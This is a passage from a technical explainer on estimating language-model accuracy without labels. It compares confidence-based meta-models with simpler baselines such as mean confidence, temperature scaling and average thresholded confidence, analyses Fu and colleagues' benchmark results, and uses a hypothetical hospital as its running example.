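A low MAE may only mean that the datasets are all about equally hard. OPT-6.7B averaged 26.7% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between datasets. Guessing the average accuracy of the seen datasets gave an error of 3.48 points, lower than the best meta-model's 3.76. On the other multiple-choice collection, LLaMA-7B's accuracy varied much more. Guessing the average was off by 10.26 points, and the best meta-model cut that error by about half, to 5.22. This result is much better evidence that confidence scores are informative, even though the meta-model's error was larger than on MMLU.

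Some of the variation on MMLU is probably due to chance. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across sets of 100 questions. Many MMLU datasets are about that size, so there may have been little real variation for any method to predict.

Hu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained and tested on data from the same dataset. Guessing the average gave an error of 3.50 points over their ten datasets, and the best single-feature regressions gave 3.40. Errors were generally larger when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. In the worst multiple-choice or classification case, where they trained on commonsense questions and tested on judging summaries, even the best method was off by 24.9 points.

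Ye and colleagues warn that a low error may only mean that the scores hardly vary. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, accounts for this by comparing the squared errors with those from always guessing the mean. However, $R^2$ values are hard to compare between collections, because each collection has a different variance. A simple solution is to report the MAE next to the error from always guessing the mean, as Fu and colleagues do.

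The MAE also gives no range for a single target. An MAE of 5 points could come from ten datasets that are each off by 5 points, or from nine that are off by 1 point and one that is off by 41. With a labelled sample, you can calculate a range. Suppose the model gets 20 of 32 labelled questions right. The usual 95% interval is 62.5% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If every answer is right, the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Here, the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 77%, so a single estimate can be off by much more than the expected error of about 7 points.

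The hospital could get a rough range for a meta-model's estimate from the meta-model's errors on held-out datasets. If the target resembles 13 such datasets, there is a 13 in 14 chance that the error on the target will be no larger than the largest error on those datasets. But the hospital can't check that resemblance without labels.

The hospital also cannot rely on the estimates to choose between similar prompts. Suppose the estimates have an MAE of 5 points and one prompt is truly 2 points better than another. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better prompt gets the higher estimate only 59% of the time. But errors on the same questions may well be similar, in which case they partly cancel when the prompts are compared. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the chance rises to 76%. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason.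 However, prompts chosen by Fu and colleagues' meta-model achieved only a small part of the possible gain, which suggests that much of the error did not cancel.

### Correlation and calibration error

Pearson correlation ($r$) measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line when plotted against the true accuracies. It ignores a constant error, so it can be perfect when every estimate is badly wrong. It can also be as bad as possible when the estimates are all close:

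| True accuracies | Estimates | MAE | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20 points | 1 |
| 50%, 52%, 54% | 53%, 52%, 51% | 2 points | −1 |

The first pattern appears in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results. They trained their estimator either on two benchmarks of medium difficulty or on an easy one and a hard one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.98 with either pair, but the MAE was 13 points with the medium benchmarks and 7 with the other pair. For Qwen3 4B, the medium benchmarks gave both a higher correlation (0.98 against 0.93) and a higher MAE (13 points against 8). Correlation is more useful if the hospital wants to know which department's questions the model handles worst. The hospital needs a low MAE if it wants to know whether the accuracy is nearer 45% or 85%.

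Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the confidence in individual answers matches how often they are right. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model has 90% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the other half, and gets 70% right in each half. Confidence is off by 20 points in both bins, so the ECE is 20 points. But the average confidence is 70%, the same as the true accuracy, because the two gaps cancel. Fu and colleagues note that the MAE of average confidence is much like an ECE in which each dataset is one bin.

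A meta-model can also be accurate when the gaps don't cancel. If a model always has a confidence of 0.9 but gets only 60% of its answers right, the ECE is 30 points, and average confidence overestimates accuracy by 30 points. A meta-model trained on datasets with the same overconfidence would estimate 60%. The confidence scores can be poorly calibrated as long as they are wrong in the same way on the seen datasets and the target.

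## Which simpler estimates does a meta-model have to beat?

Fu and colleagues compare their meta-models with four simpler estimates: the average accuracy on the seen datasets, the mean confidence on the target, the mean confidence after temperature scaling, and average thresholded confidence (ATC). Each estimate is right under some assumption about the target. A meta-model also relies on an assumption, and it is worth building only if that assumption holds more often than those behind the simpler estimates.

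### The average accuracy on the seen datasets

The crudest estimate uses nothing from the target. It is the average accuracy over $r$ seen datasets with $K$ prompts each:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{rK}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{acc}_{i,j}$$

The toy history, nutrition and law datasets give an estimate of 52%, which is 9 points too low for the hospital's nursing questions and 2 points too low for its pharmacy questions.

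The average works well if the target is a random draw from the same pool as the seen datasets and accuracy varies little within that pool. For normally distributed accuracies, the expected error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. On MMLU, this rule gives errors of 3.5, 4.2, 5.1 and 9.4 points for the four language models, and Fu and colleagues report 3.48, 4.28, 5.26 and 9.90. They also report an error of 18.0 points for OPT-13B on free-text questions, which is probably a mistake because the standard deviation is only 6.3.

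A hospital's questions are not a random draw from public benchmarks. If they are harder than the benchmark questions, the estimate will be too high.

The average is still hard to beat when the labelled data resemble the target. When Hu and colleagues took the labelled and target data from the same dataset, the average had a lower error on every dataset than the other estimates without regression. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2024) estimated the F1 scores of five language models on 13 free-text tasks. The average was off by 6.74 points overall, compared with 4.72 for the best meta-model.

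### The mean confidence on the target

The second estimate is the average of the confidence scores on the target's $m$ questions:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}}s(x)$$

Fu and colleagues also average the model's confidence over the test prompts. This is the only one of the four estimates that needs no labelled datasets. It is right if the model is calibrated on the target, or if the model's overconfidence on some answers cancels its underconfidence on others. For the hospital, the estimate is 4 points too high on nursing and 11 points too high on pharmacy.

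Fu and colleagues use average confidence only for closed-set questions, because a negative log-likelihood (NLL) can't estimate an F1 score. Hu and colleagues still average the NLLs, after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. But a rescaled NLL isn't a probability, so the average could be far from the true score even if the model's token probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

Mean confidence was the worst of the simple estimates in Hu and colleagues' tests, with an average error of 28.7 points over ten datasets. They attribute this to overconfidence. The rescaling may explain part of the error, since three of the ten datasets had free-text answers. On Fu and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets, the error was 5 to 13 points. The studies also differ in that Hu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Fu and colleagues used only base models.

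### How instruction tuning changes calibration

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. It reports expected calibration error (ECE) computed with ten bins, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
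| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 79.7% | 2.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 70.4% | 0.9 | 26.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.6% | 76.4% | 5.6 | 20.8 |

Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the mean confidence of base Llama-3.1-8B must have been within 0.9 points of its accuracy on MMLU as a whole. The difference could be larger on single subjects.

For the instruct versions, using mean confidence to estimate accuracy would probably have given an error about as large as the ECE. Kong and colleagues recalculated the ECE with different numbers and kinds of bins, and it hardly changed, as you would expect if the models were overconfident in every bin. In that case, the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had an accuracy of 70%, would have had a mean confidence of about 96%.

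Instruction tuning may not be the only cause. The base models answered directly, whereas the instruct models wrote out their reasoning first, and Kong and colleagues then read the confidence from the final answer token. Reasoning alone can push these scores towards 1. The table therefore shows how badly mean confidence would do for an instruct model in ordinary use, but it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of reasoning.

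Kong and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no labels. They assume the base model is calibrated and use unlabelled questions to change the instruct model's confidence by the smallest amount that makes it consistent with the base model's. This lowered the ECE on MMLU to 5.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.3 for Ministral-3-8B, but only to 14.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The hospital would need labels to check that the base model is the better calibrated of the two. On MMLU, Kong and colleagues found that this took 48 to 110 labelled questions on average, depending on the model. With that many labels, the hospital could estimate the accuracy directly to within about 3 to 5 points.

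### Mean confidence after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling softens or sharpens a model's probabilities with a single number, the temperature $\tau$. If $z_y$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for option $y$, the scaled probability is

$$p_y(\tau)=\frac{\exp(z_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y}\exp(z_{y'}/\tau)}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the options' scores closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. In the planet question, setting $\tau=2$ lowers Jupiter's score from 0.625 to 0.43. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

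The usual way to fit $\tau$ is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers in a labelled dataset. Fu and colleagues instead fit it to dataset averages, bringing mean confidence on the seen datasets as close as possible to accuracy, so their version is in effect a meta-model with one parameter. Fitting to averages makes sense for dataset-level estimates, because the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood can still leave a gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

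Temperature scaling assumes that the temperature that corrects the seen datasets also corrects the target. Suppose the model is overconfident on history and underconfident on law. History needs a temperature above 1 and law needs one below 1, so no single value corrects both. Scaling reduced the error in some of Fu and colleagues' results and raised it in others. On the multiple-choice collection other than MMLU, it cut the error for OPT-6.7B from 13.42 to 4.60 points. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, it raised the error from 5.10 to 14.06 points.

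Some of temperature scaling's success may have little to do with confidence. As the temperature rises, every score approaches one divided by the number of options, the accuracy of random guessing. OPT-13B had an average accuracy of only 33.7% on the collection that mixes two-option and five-option datasets. Scaling cut the estimation error there from 7.14 to 2.72 points, close to the best meta-model's 2.54. If the model was mostly guessing, scaled scores near 0.5 on two-option datasets and 0.2 on five-option datasets would be good estimates whatever the questions were about. One divided by the number of options would have been a useful fifth baseline, since it doesn't require running the language model.

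Temperature scaling can remove most of an instruct model's overconfidence when it is fitted on labels from the same benchmark. Kong and colleagues fitted a temperature on 1,531 labelled MMLU questions, which lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 26.1 to 3.9 points. But Hu and colleagues found that scaling did not fix the overconfidence of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The studies used different datasets and prompts, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

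### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced ATC for image and text classifiers. It counts an answer as right if its score reaches a threshold $t$. The threshold comes from labelled data, where the share of the $n$ scores below $t$ must equal the error rate:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[s_i<t]=1-\text{acc}_{\text{labelled}},\qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{ATC}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s'_j\ge t]$$

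The estimate is the share of the $m$ target scores $s'_j$ that reach the threshold. Suppose the hospital has ten labelled answers and ten unlabelled ones, sorted by score:

| Labelled score | Correct? | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | no | 0.31 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.45 |
| 0.58 | no | 0.52 |
| 0.66 | yes | 0.55 |
| 0.71 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.69 |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.77 |
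| 0.93 | yes | 0.85 |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.94 |

Four of the ten labelled answers are wrong, so the threshold must be set so that four of their scores lie below it. Any value between 0.58 and 0.66 works, such as 0.62. Four of the target scores are above 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 40%. Using the mean confidence on the target would have given 61%.

The threshold misclassifies two of the labelled answers. The answer with a score of 0.42 is right but falls below it, and the one with 0.80 is wrong but lies above it. These mistakes cancel, and ATC is accurate on the target if the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it there too. The model doesn't need to be calibrated. If every score were squared, for instance, the threshold would move with the scores and the estimate would be the same.

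Garg and colleagues show how this balance can fail in a simple model with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that is only correlated with it. If only the strength of the correlation changes, ATC still gives the right accuracy. But if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the target data, some of the low-confidence right answers can disappear. The confidently wrong answers remain, and fewer low-confidence right answers are left to offset them, so ATC overestimates the accuracy.

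In tests on real classifiers, Garg and colleagues found that ATC was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Its error was much larger when the target data contained new kinds of object within the familiar classes, rising from 4.2 to 11.4 points in one collection of animal photographs.

A new question dataset is usually a bigger change than a new breed of dog in image classification. Fu and colleagues fit a separate ATC threshold on each seen dataset and average the estimates. If scores are mostly above 0.8 on a seen dataset and mostly below 0.8 on the target, that dataset's threshold may be higher than almost all the target scores, which gives an accuracy estimate near 0%. ATC did badly in their 2023 tests, and Wang and colleagues reported an error of 39.8 points for the same averaged version. However, ATC did well in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's 2026 tests.

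### Why no estimate works for every target

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every model and every target. Two different answer keys can both be consistent with the labelled data and the target questions. A model that follows the first key wherever the two disagree is more accurate if the first key is correct than if the second one is. But the estimator has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

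We can therefore determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if the assumptions allow just one answer key, or just one probability distribution over answers for each question if the answers are uncertain. Building an estimator that works for every possible model is as hard as finding the answers.

Two common assumptions in the study of classifiers each settle the question, but in different ways. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the inputs with a given label look the same as before. Each assumption leads to a formula that re-weights the errors on the labelled data, written here with $p_s$ for the labelled data, $p_t$ for the target and $f$ for the classifier:

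$$\text{err}_{\text{covariate}}=\mathbb E_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y]\right],\qquad \text{err}_{\text{label}}=\mathbb E_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y]\right]$$

Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two formulas produce different error rates from the same data. Nothing in the unlabelled data shows which formula to use.

Question answering seems to meet one condition of covariate shift, since the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on which dataset it is in. But the re-weighting formula also requires every kind of target question to occur in the labelled data. If no labelled dataset covers drug interactions, there are no errors on drug interactions to re-weight.

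The same problem arises with confidence scores. Suppose the hospital has two sets of 100 four-option questions, and in each set the model gives 60 answers a score of 0.95 and 40 answers a score of 0.40. The first set is about long-established treatments, and the model gets 57 of the high-scoring answers and 16 of the others right. The second set is about treatments whose guidelines changed after the model's training. The model gives many outdated answers with high confidence, so it gets only 33 of the 60 high-scoring answers right, plus 16 of the others.

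| | Established treatments | Changed guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 73% | 49% |
| Average accuracy on seen datasets | 52% | 52% |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Mean confidence with $\tau=2$ | 56% | 56% |
| ATC with a threshold of 0.62 | 60% | 60% |

The row for $\tau=2$ assumes the three other options share the remaining probability equally. A meta-model that uses only the confidence vector would also give both sets the same estimate. Since the true accuracies are 24 points apart, any single estimate is off by at least 12 points on one of the sets.

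*BAS* (2026) tested the confidence that twelve language models report in their own answers to general-knowledge questions, medical exam questions and competition mathematics problems. It found that the same model can judge its confidence accurately on some tasks and be severely overconfident on others. Token probabilities are a different measure of confidence, but they can go wrong in the same way.

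### What a meta-model assumes instead

A meta-model relies on datasets with similar confidence vectors having similar accuracies. In particular, the target's accuracy must be close to $g(v_{\text{target}})$, where $g(v)$ is the typical accuracy of seen datasets with confidence vector $v$.

Holding out seen datasets can test whether this is true of those datasets, but not of the hospital's own questions. The questions about changed guidelines could have close neighbours among the seen datasets and still get a bad estimate.

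Three of the simpler estimates are special cases of $g$. The average accuracy is a constant, the mean confidence is roughly the average of the vector's entries, and ATC with a fixed threshold is roughly the share of entries above that threshold. A flexible regression could in principle learn any of these. When a meta-model does worse than one of them, a likely reason is that it had too few datasets to learn from, whereas the simpler estimate needs almost no fitting.

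There is some evidence that overconfidence carries over from one dataset to another. In Kong and colleagues' results, the ECE of the three instruct models was 14.9, 26.1 and 20.8 points on MMLU, and 13.6, 21.0 and 16.9 points on CommonsenseQA. If these figures are close to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, subtracting the MMLU gap from the mean confidence on CommonsenseQA would leave errors of only about 1 to 5 points. This correction is itself a simple estimate, which Garg and colleagues call the difference of confidences:

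$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\text{acc}_{\text{labelled}}+\left(\text{conf}_{\text{target}}-\text{conf}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

The difference of confidences did less well on Garg and colleagues' animal photographs, where it was off by 24.4 points when the target contained new kinds of animal. They then fitted a regression to predict the true accuracy from this estimate, using labelled targets that contained only familiar kinds of animal. The regression cut the error to 13.3 points, but ATC, which uses a single threshold, had an error of 10.2 points without any regression.

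## How accurate were the estimates across four models and three dataset collections?

The 2023 benchmark by Fu and colleagues covered twelve settings, each pairing one language model with one collection of datasets. The best meta-model's accuracy estimates were off by 2.5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the setting. Its error was lower than that of the best simple estimate in eight of the twelve settings, but its two smallest errors came from language models that were probably doing little more than guessing.

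### Four models and 91 datasets

The language models were OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, which Meta released in 2022, and LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which it released in early 2023. The numbers in their names are their sizes in billions of parameters. All four are base models and are weak by current standards.

The first collection is the 57 subjects of MMLU, which range from abstract algebra to virology. The second has 21 other multiple-choice datasets, which test skills such as common sense and reading comprehension. The third has 13 closed-book datasets, in which the model writes a short factual answer without a passage to consult.

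For each MMLU subject, Fu and colleagues drew 30 sets of solved examples (ten sets each of three, four and five examples) and combined each set with each of five introductions, making 150 prompts. One introduction describes the model as an expert in the subject, and another is blank. For each of the other 34 datasets, they drew 30 sets of three examples and 30 sets of four, without an introduction, making 60 prompts. Running every prompt on all four models gave the 42,360 observations mentioned earlier.

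### The twelve settings

The estimates in the table below use only confidence vectors. Errors are MAEs in percentage points. The last column gives the size of the labelled sample that gives a similar error, rounded down as described earlier.

| Datasets | Language model | Accuracy, with standard deviation | Best meta-model | Best simple estimate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OPT-6.7B | 26.7% ± 4.4 | 3.76 | 3.48 (average accuracy) | 32 |
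| MMLU | OPT-13B | 26.8% ± 5.3 | 4.54 | 4.28 (average accuracy) | 32 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 31.1% ± 6.3 | 5.42 | 5.26 (average accuracy) | 32 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 45.5% ± 11.7 | 5.00 | 5.10 (mean confidence) | 32 |
| Multiple choice | OPT-6.7B | 33.2% ± 9.8 | 2.60 | 4.60 (temperature scaling) | 128 |
| Multiple choice | OPT-13B | 33.7% ± 12.1 | 2.54 | 2.72 (temperature scaling) | 128 |
| Multiple choice | LLaMA-7B | 39.0% ± 10.5 | 5.22 | 6.32 (temperature scaling) | 32 |
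| Multiple choice | LLaMA-13B | 50.3% ± 12.8 | 11.04 | 8.58 (mean confidence) | 8 |
| Closed-book | OPT-6.7B | 17.5% ± 5.9 | 6.46 | 8.38 (average accuracy) | 16 |
| Closed-book | OPT-13B | 19.3% ± 6.3 | 5.84 | 18.00 (average accuracy) | 16 |
| Closed-book | LLaMA-7B | 23.7% ± 10.4 | 6.32 | 11.62 (average accuracy) | 16 |
| Closed-book | LLaMA-13B | 29.3% ± 12.4 | 8.08 | 13.14 (average accuracy) | 8 |

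The meta-model lost on three of the four MMLU settings and on multiple choice with LLaMA-13B. Two of its eight wins are practically ties. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, it led by 0.10 points, while the two methods' errors had standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.86 across test groups. For OPT-13B on multiple choice, it led by 0.18 points, and both standard deviations were above 1.

The table compares methods that someone picked after seeing the errors, which the hospital can't do. It would have to commit to one method. These are the average errors over the eight MMLU and multiple-choice settings when the method stays the same throughout:

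| Method | Average error over eight settings |
|---|---|
| XGBoost meta-model | 5.1 points |
| Mean confidence after temperature scaling | 6.9 |
| Mean confidence | 7.7 |
| Average accuracy on the seen datasets | 8.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 27.0 |

Picking the best simple estimate for each setting with hindsight would give an average error of 5.0 points, almost the same as XGBoost's. But each simple estimate failed badly on some settings, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use. This seems to be the best argument for a meta-model in these results, better than the count of wins.

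The comparison may be a little unfair to temperature scaling, because errors of about 14 points in both LLaMA-13B settings raise its average. Over the other six settings, its average error was 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for XGBoost. A temperature of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, so a search that included 1 should have done about as well as unscaled confidence, at least on the seen datasets. The search may have chosen a poor temperature for LLaMA-13B for some technical reason.

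### Where the language model was guessing

Both OPT models averaged about 27% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Much of the variation between subjects was probably chance, as noted earlier for OPT-6.7B, so it is hard to do better than predicting the average accuracy for every subject. LLaMA-7B was not much better, at 31%, so all three settings are a poor test of any estimator.

For OPT on the other multiple-choice datasets, the meta-model improved much more on guessing the average, with an error of about 2.5 points instead of about 11. This may be largely because OPT performed close to chance, which varies between datasets because they have between two and eight options per question. A model that guessed at random on all 21 datasets would average about 32%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between datasets. OPT-13B averaged 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.1.

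OPT-13B's accuracy was therefore probably close to chance, and it varied mainly because the number of answer options did. A meta-model can infer the number of options from the lowest entries of the confidence vector. That number would be enough for a very good estimate of accuracy, even if the confidence scores carried no information about OPT-13B's knowledge.

These are also the two settings that lift the headline average from about 22 labels per task to 40.

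### Where the language model knew more

The LLaMA models are a better test because they scored above chance and their accuracies varied more. On multiple choice with LLaMA-7B, the meta-model halved the error of guessing the average and also beat mean confidence (6.88 points) and temperature scaling. The number of options may have helped here too, but it can't fully explain the result, because the model's average accuracy was about 7 points above chance.

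For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, the meta-model again roughly halved the error of guessing the average, from 9.90 to 5.00 points. The confidence scores were clearly informative here, but they were also close to calibrated, so the plain mean confidence did as well as the meta-model and required no seen datasets.

The estimates were least accurate for LLaMA-13B on multiple choice. The three types of meta-model were off by 11.0 to 11.5 points, and guessing the average was off by 11.4, so the meta-models had learned almost nothing that carried over to new datasets. Mean confidence was off by 8.58 points, so the confidence scores contained some information that the meta-models failed to use. The datasets and procedure were the same as for LLaMA-7B, where the error was less than half as large. A meta-model that works for one language model may therefore fail for a larger one in the same family, and the hospital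 would have to test the method again on seen datasets whenever it changed models.

Fu and colleagues also compare the errors with the standard deviation of the accuracies. The best meta-model's error was smaller than the standard deviation in eleven of the twelve settings, and 32.5% smaller on average. The standard deviation is easy to beat, though, because guessing the average accuracy already gives an error of about 0.8 standard deviations. The best meta-model's error was above 0.8 standard deviations in six settings.

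### Closed-book questions

The meta-model gave the most accurate estimates in all four closed-book settings, by margins of 2 to 12 points. It was compared with only two baselines there, the average accuracy and ATC, because mean confidence and temperature scaling don't work with NLLs. ATC's estimates were off by 30 points or more.

The largest of these wins is the least trustworthy, because the 18.00-point error reported for guessing the average with OPT-13B is probably a mistake. An error of about 5 to 8 points would fit the spread of the scores, and the meta-model's error of 5.84 could then be a narrow win or a narrow loss.

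Related datasets may have helped the meta-model here, as in the multiple-choice collection. Two of the thirteen datasets come from T-REx, a set of facts matched to Wikipedia text, and two from the SQuAD reading test, with different formats and selections of questions. The errors still varied a lot between test groups. For LLaMA-13B, the best meta-model's average error was 8.08 points, with a standard deviation of 2.99.

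On closed-book questions, the meta-models beat guessing the average by a convincing margin for the two LLaMA models, which shows that NLLs carry some information about F1 scores on short factual questions. But errors of 6 to 8 points are large for models whose mean F1 was only 24% to 29%. The hospital could get the same precision by labelling somewhere between 8 and 32 answers.

### Why average thresholded confidence did so badly

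ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points in every setting, far more than guessing the average. Fu and colleagues call it a weak baseline but don't explain why.

ATC's error for OPT-6.7B on multiple choice was 37.6 points, while the model's accuracy averaged 33%. An underestimate can't be larger than the accuracy itself, so ATC must have greatly overestimated the accuracy on at least some datasets.

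Averaging over single-dataset thresholds is a likely reason, though this is an inference. A threshold that is too high for the target gives an estimate near 0%, and one that is too low gives an estimate near 100%. For example, a threshold of 0.4 from a five-option dataset is below every score on a two-option target. The average of many such extreme estimates depends little on the target's accuracy.

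This would also explain why ATC did somewhat better on MMLU, where every question has four options. Its errors there were 20 to 25 points, compared with 24 to 38 on the other multiple-choice datasets. But an error of 20 points is still very poor, so differences in the number of options can't be the only problem. Fu and colleagues didn't test a single threshold fitted on all the seen datasets together, which might have been a stronger baseline.

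### Seven, eight or nine wins

Fu and colleagues give different counts of the settings in which the meta-model beat every simple estimate: seven in an earlier version of the paper, eight in the main text of the published version, and nine in the caption of the full results table in its appendix. The abstract in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's online archive, still gives seven.

The earlier count of seven wins included LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where the meta-model won only when it used embedding vectors. The published main text counts only wins with confidence vectors, so it drops that setting. However, new runs turned narrow losses into wins for LLaMA-13B on MMLU and LLaMA-7B on multiple choice, bringing the total to eight. The appendix allows all three kinds of vector, which restores LLaMA-7B on MMLU (4.52 points with embeddings, against 5.26 for guessing the average) and brings the total to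 nine.

The new runs give some idea of how stable the results are. For LLaMA-7B on multiple choice, the best meta-model's error fell from 6.40 to 5.22 points between the versions, although the number of prompts and their description did not change. A one-point difference between two methods in this benchmark is therefore probably too small to show that one is better.

The earlier version also left temperature scaling out of the comparison. Its best result was for OPT-13B on multiple choice, where the meta-model was off by 2.46 points and the best simple estimate by 7.14. Adding temperature scaling reduced that lead from 4.7 points to 0.18. The meta-model's error barely changed, so the lead had depended mostly on which simple estimates it was compared with.

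The average size of the wins is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues report that, in the eight winning settings, the meta-model's error was 23.67% lower than that of the best simple estimate, but the published table gives 30.5%. The reported figure seems to come from a mistake in the paper's earlier version. The main table there lists ATC's error for OPT-13B on closed-book questions as 6.70 points, which is identical to the labelled sample's error and looks like a copying mistake. Using 6.70 instead of 18.00 as the best simple estimate's error in that setting gives exactly 23.67%. The published table corrects ATC's error to 30.34. Neither percentage is reliable while the 18.00 is in doubt.

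### More questions, longer vectors and more solved examples

Fu and colleagues tested different numbers of unlabelled questions, and their full results show where the improvement came from. The errors below are for XGBoost with OPT-13B on multiple choice, averaged over five vector lengths.

| Unlabelled questions | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE in points | 3.92 | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.56 |

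The first 200 extra questions account for almost two-thirds of the improvement, and the last 200 account for very little. Part of the improvement probably comes from less sampling noise. A model that gets 34% of a large pool of questions right will typically score about 2.7 points above or below that on a random 200 of them, and about 1.2 points above or below it on a random 1,000. Confidence scores can't predict the part of that deviation that is due to luck.

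At any given number of questions, vectors of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 entries gave errors within about 0.2 points of each other. This would make sense if the meta-model mainly needed to find the number of options, since a short vector is enough for that. Unfortunately, this test used the setting where OPT-13B's accuracy was close to chance, and the result might be different for a more accurate language model.

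The test of solved examples used LLaMA-13B on MMLU, which is more informative. The language model's accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 45.5% whether the prompt contained three, four or five solved examples. XGBoost was off by 4.86, 5.34 and 5.40 points respectively, and by 5.00 points with all three kinds of prompt together. Mean confidence was off by 5.00, 5.10 and 5.18 points, so it beat XGBoost with four and five examples. XGBoost's narrow win for this setting in the main table therefore depends on how the prompts are grouped.

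The mixed set had three times as many training rows as each separate set, but the extra rows made no clear difference. The training data also grew between the two versions of the paper by Fu and colleagues, from 20 prompts per MMLU subject to 150. With 7.5 times as many rows, XGBoost's error fell from 5.36 to 5.00 points for LLaMA-13B but rose by about 0.2 points for each of the other three models. The test prompts changed too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the result fits the earlier argument that the number of datasets matters more than the number of prompts.

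### Choosing a prompt

Fu and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest XGBoost estimate for each dataset. The chosen prompts did better than the average prompt in seven of the twelve settings, but on average they achieved only 15.6% of the possible gain. At that rate, if the best prompt is 5 points better than the average one, the chosen prompt is about 0.8 points better.

This figure has a simple interpretation. Suppose that, across the prompts for one dataset, estimated and true accuracies are normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$. Then

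$$\frac{\text{expected gain from the highest estimate}}{\text{expected gain from the best prompt}}=\rho$$

so a ratio of 15.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 within a dataset. The estimates would explain only about 2% of the variation in accuracy between prompts.

Between datasets, the correlation is much higher in the better settings. If a regression has half the error of always guessing the average accuracy, as it did for LLaMA-7B on multiple choice, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is roughly 0.86. Almost all of the useful signal therefore seems to come from differences between datasets, such as difficulty and number of options. When a new prompt makes the model more confident on the same questions, that is hardly any evidence that it is right more often.

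Some of the gap is unavoidable because the prompt that actually scores best out of 60 or 150 is partly lucky, particularly on MMLU subjects with only about 100 questions, and no estimator could predict luck. But in five settings the choice brought no gain, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason. If the hospital wants to compare two prompts, it would do better to label the questions on which they lead to different answers.

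### What the experiments cost, and what they leave out

The total of about 2,000 GPU hours averages a little under three minutes per observation. Fu and colleagues ran three of the language models on a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and LLaMA-13B on two of these cards. The meta-models ran on an ordinary desktop processor and took between 1.5 and 24 hours per setting to train.

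Most of the GPU time was used to run many prompts per dataset. Running one language model once on each of the 91 datasets would probably take less than a day. Since the extra prompts seem to have added little, the hospital could use a handful per dataset and spend the rest of its budget on finding more datasets.

Fu and colleagues name several limits. They tested only a few prompt wordings and numbers of solved examples, and all their free-text datasets are closed-book questions, so the results may not apply to summaries or long answers. They left out models with restricted access, such as GPT-4, because their embeddings are hard to get, and they lacked the computing power to test models above 13 billion parameters. They left out instruction-tuned models partly because instruction tuning may damage calibration.

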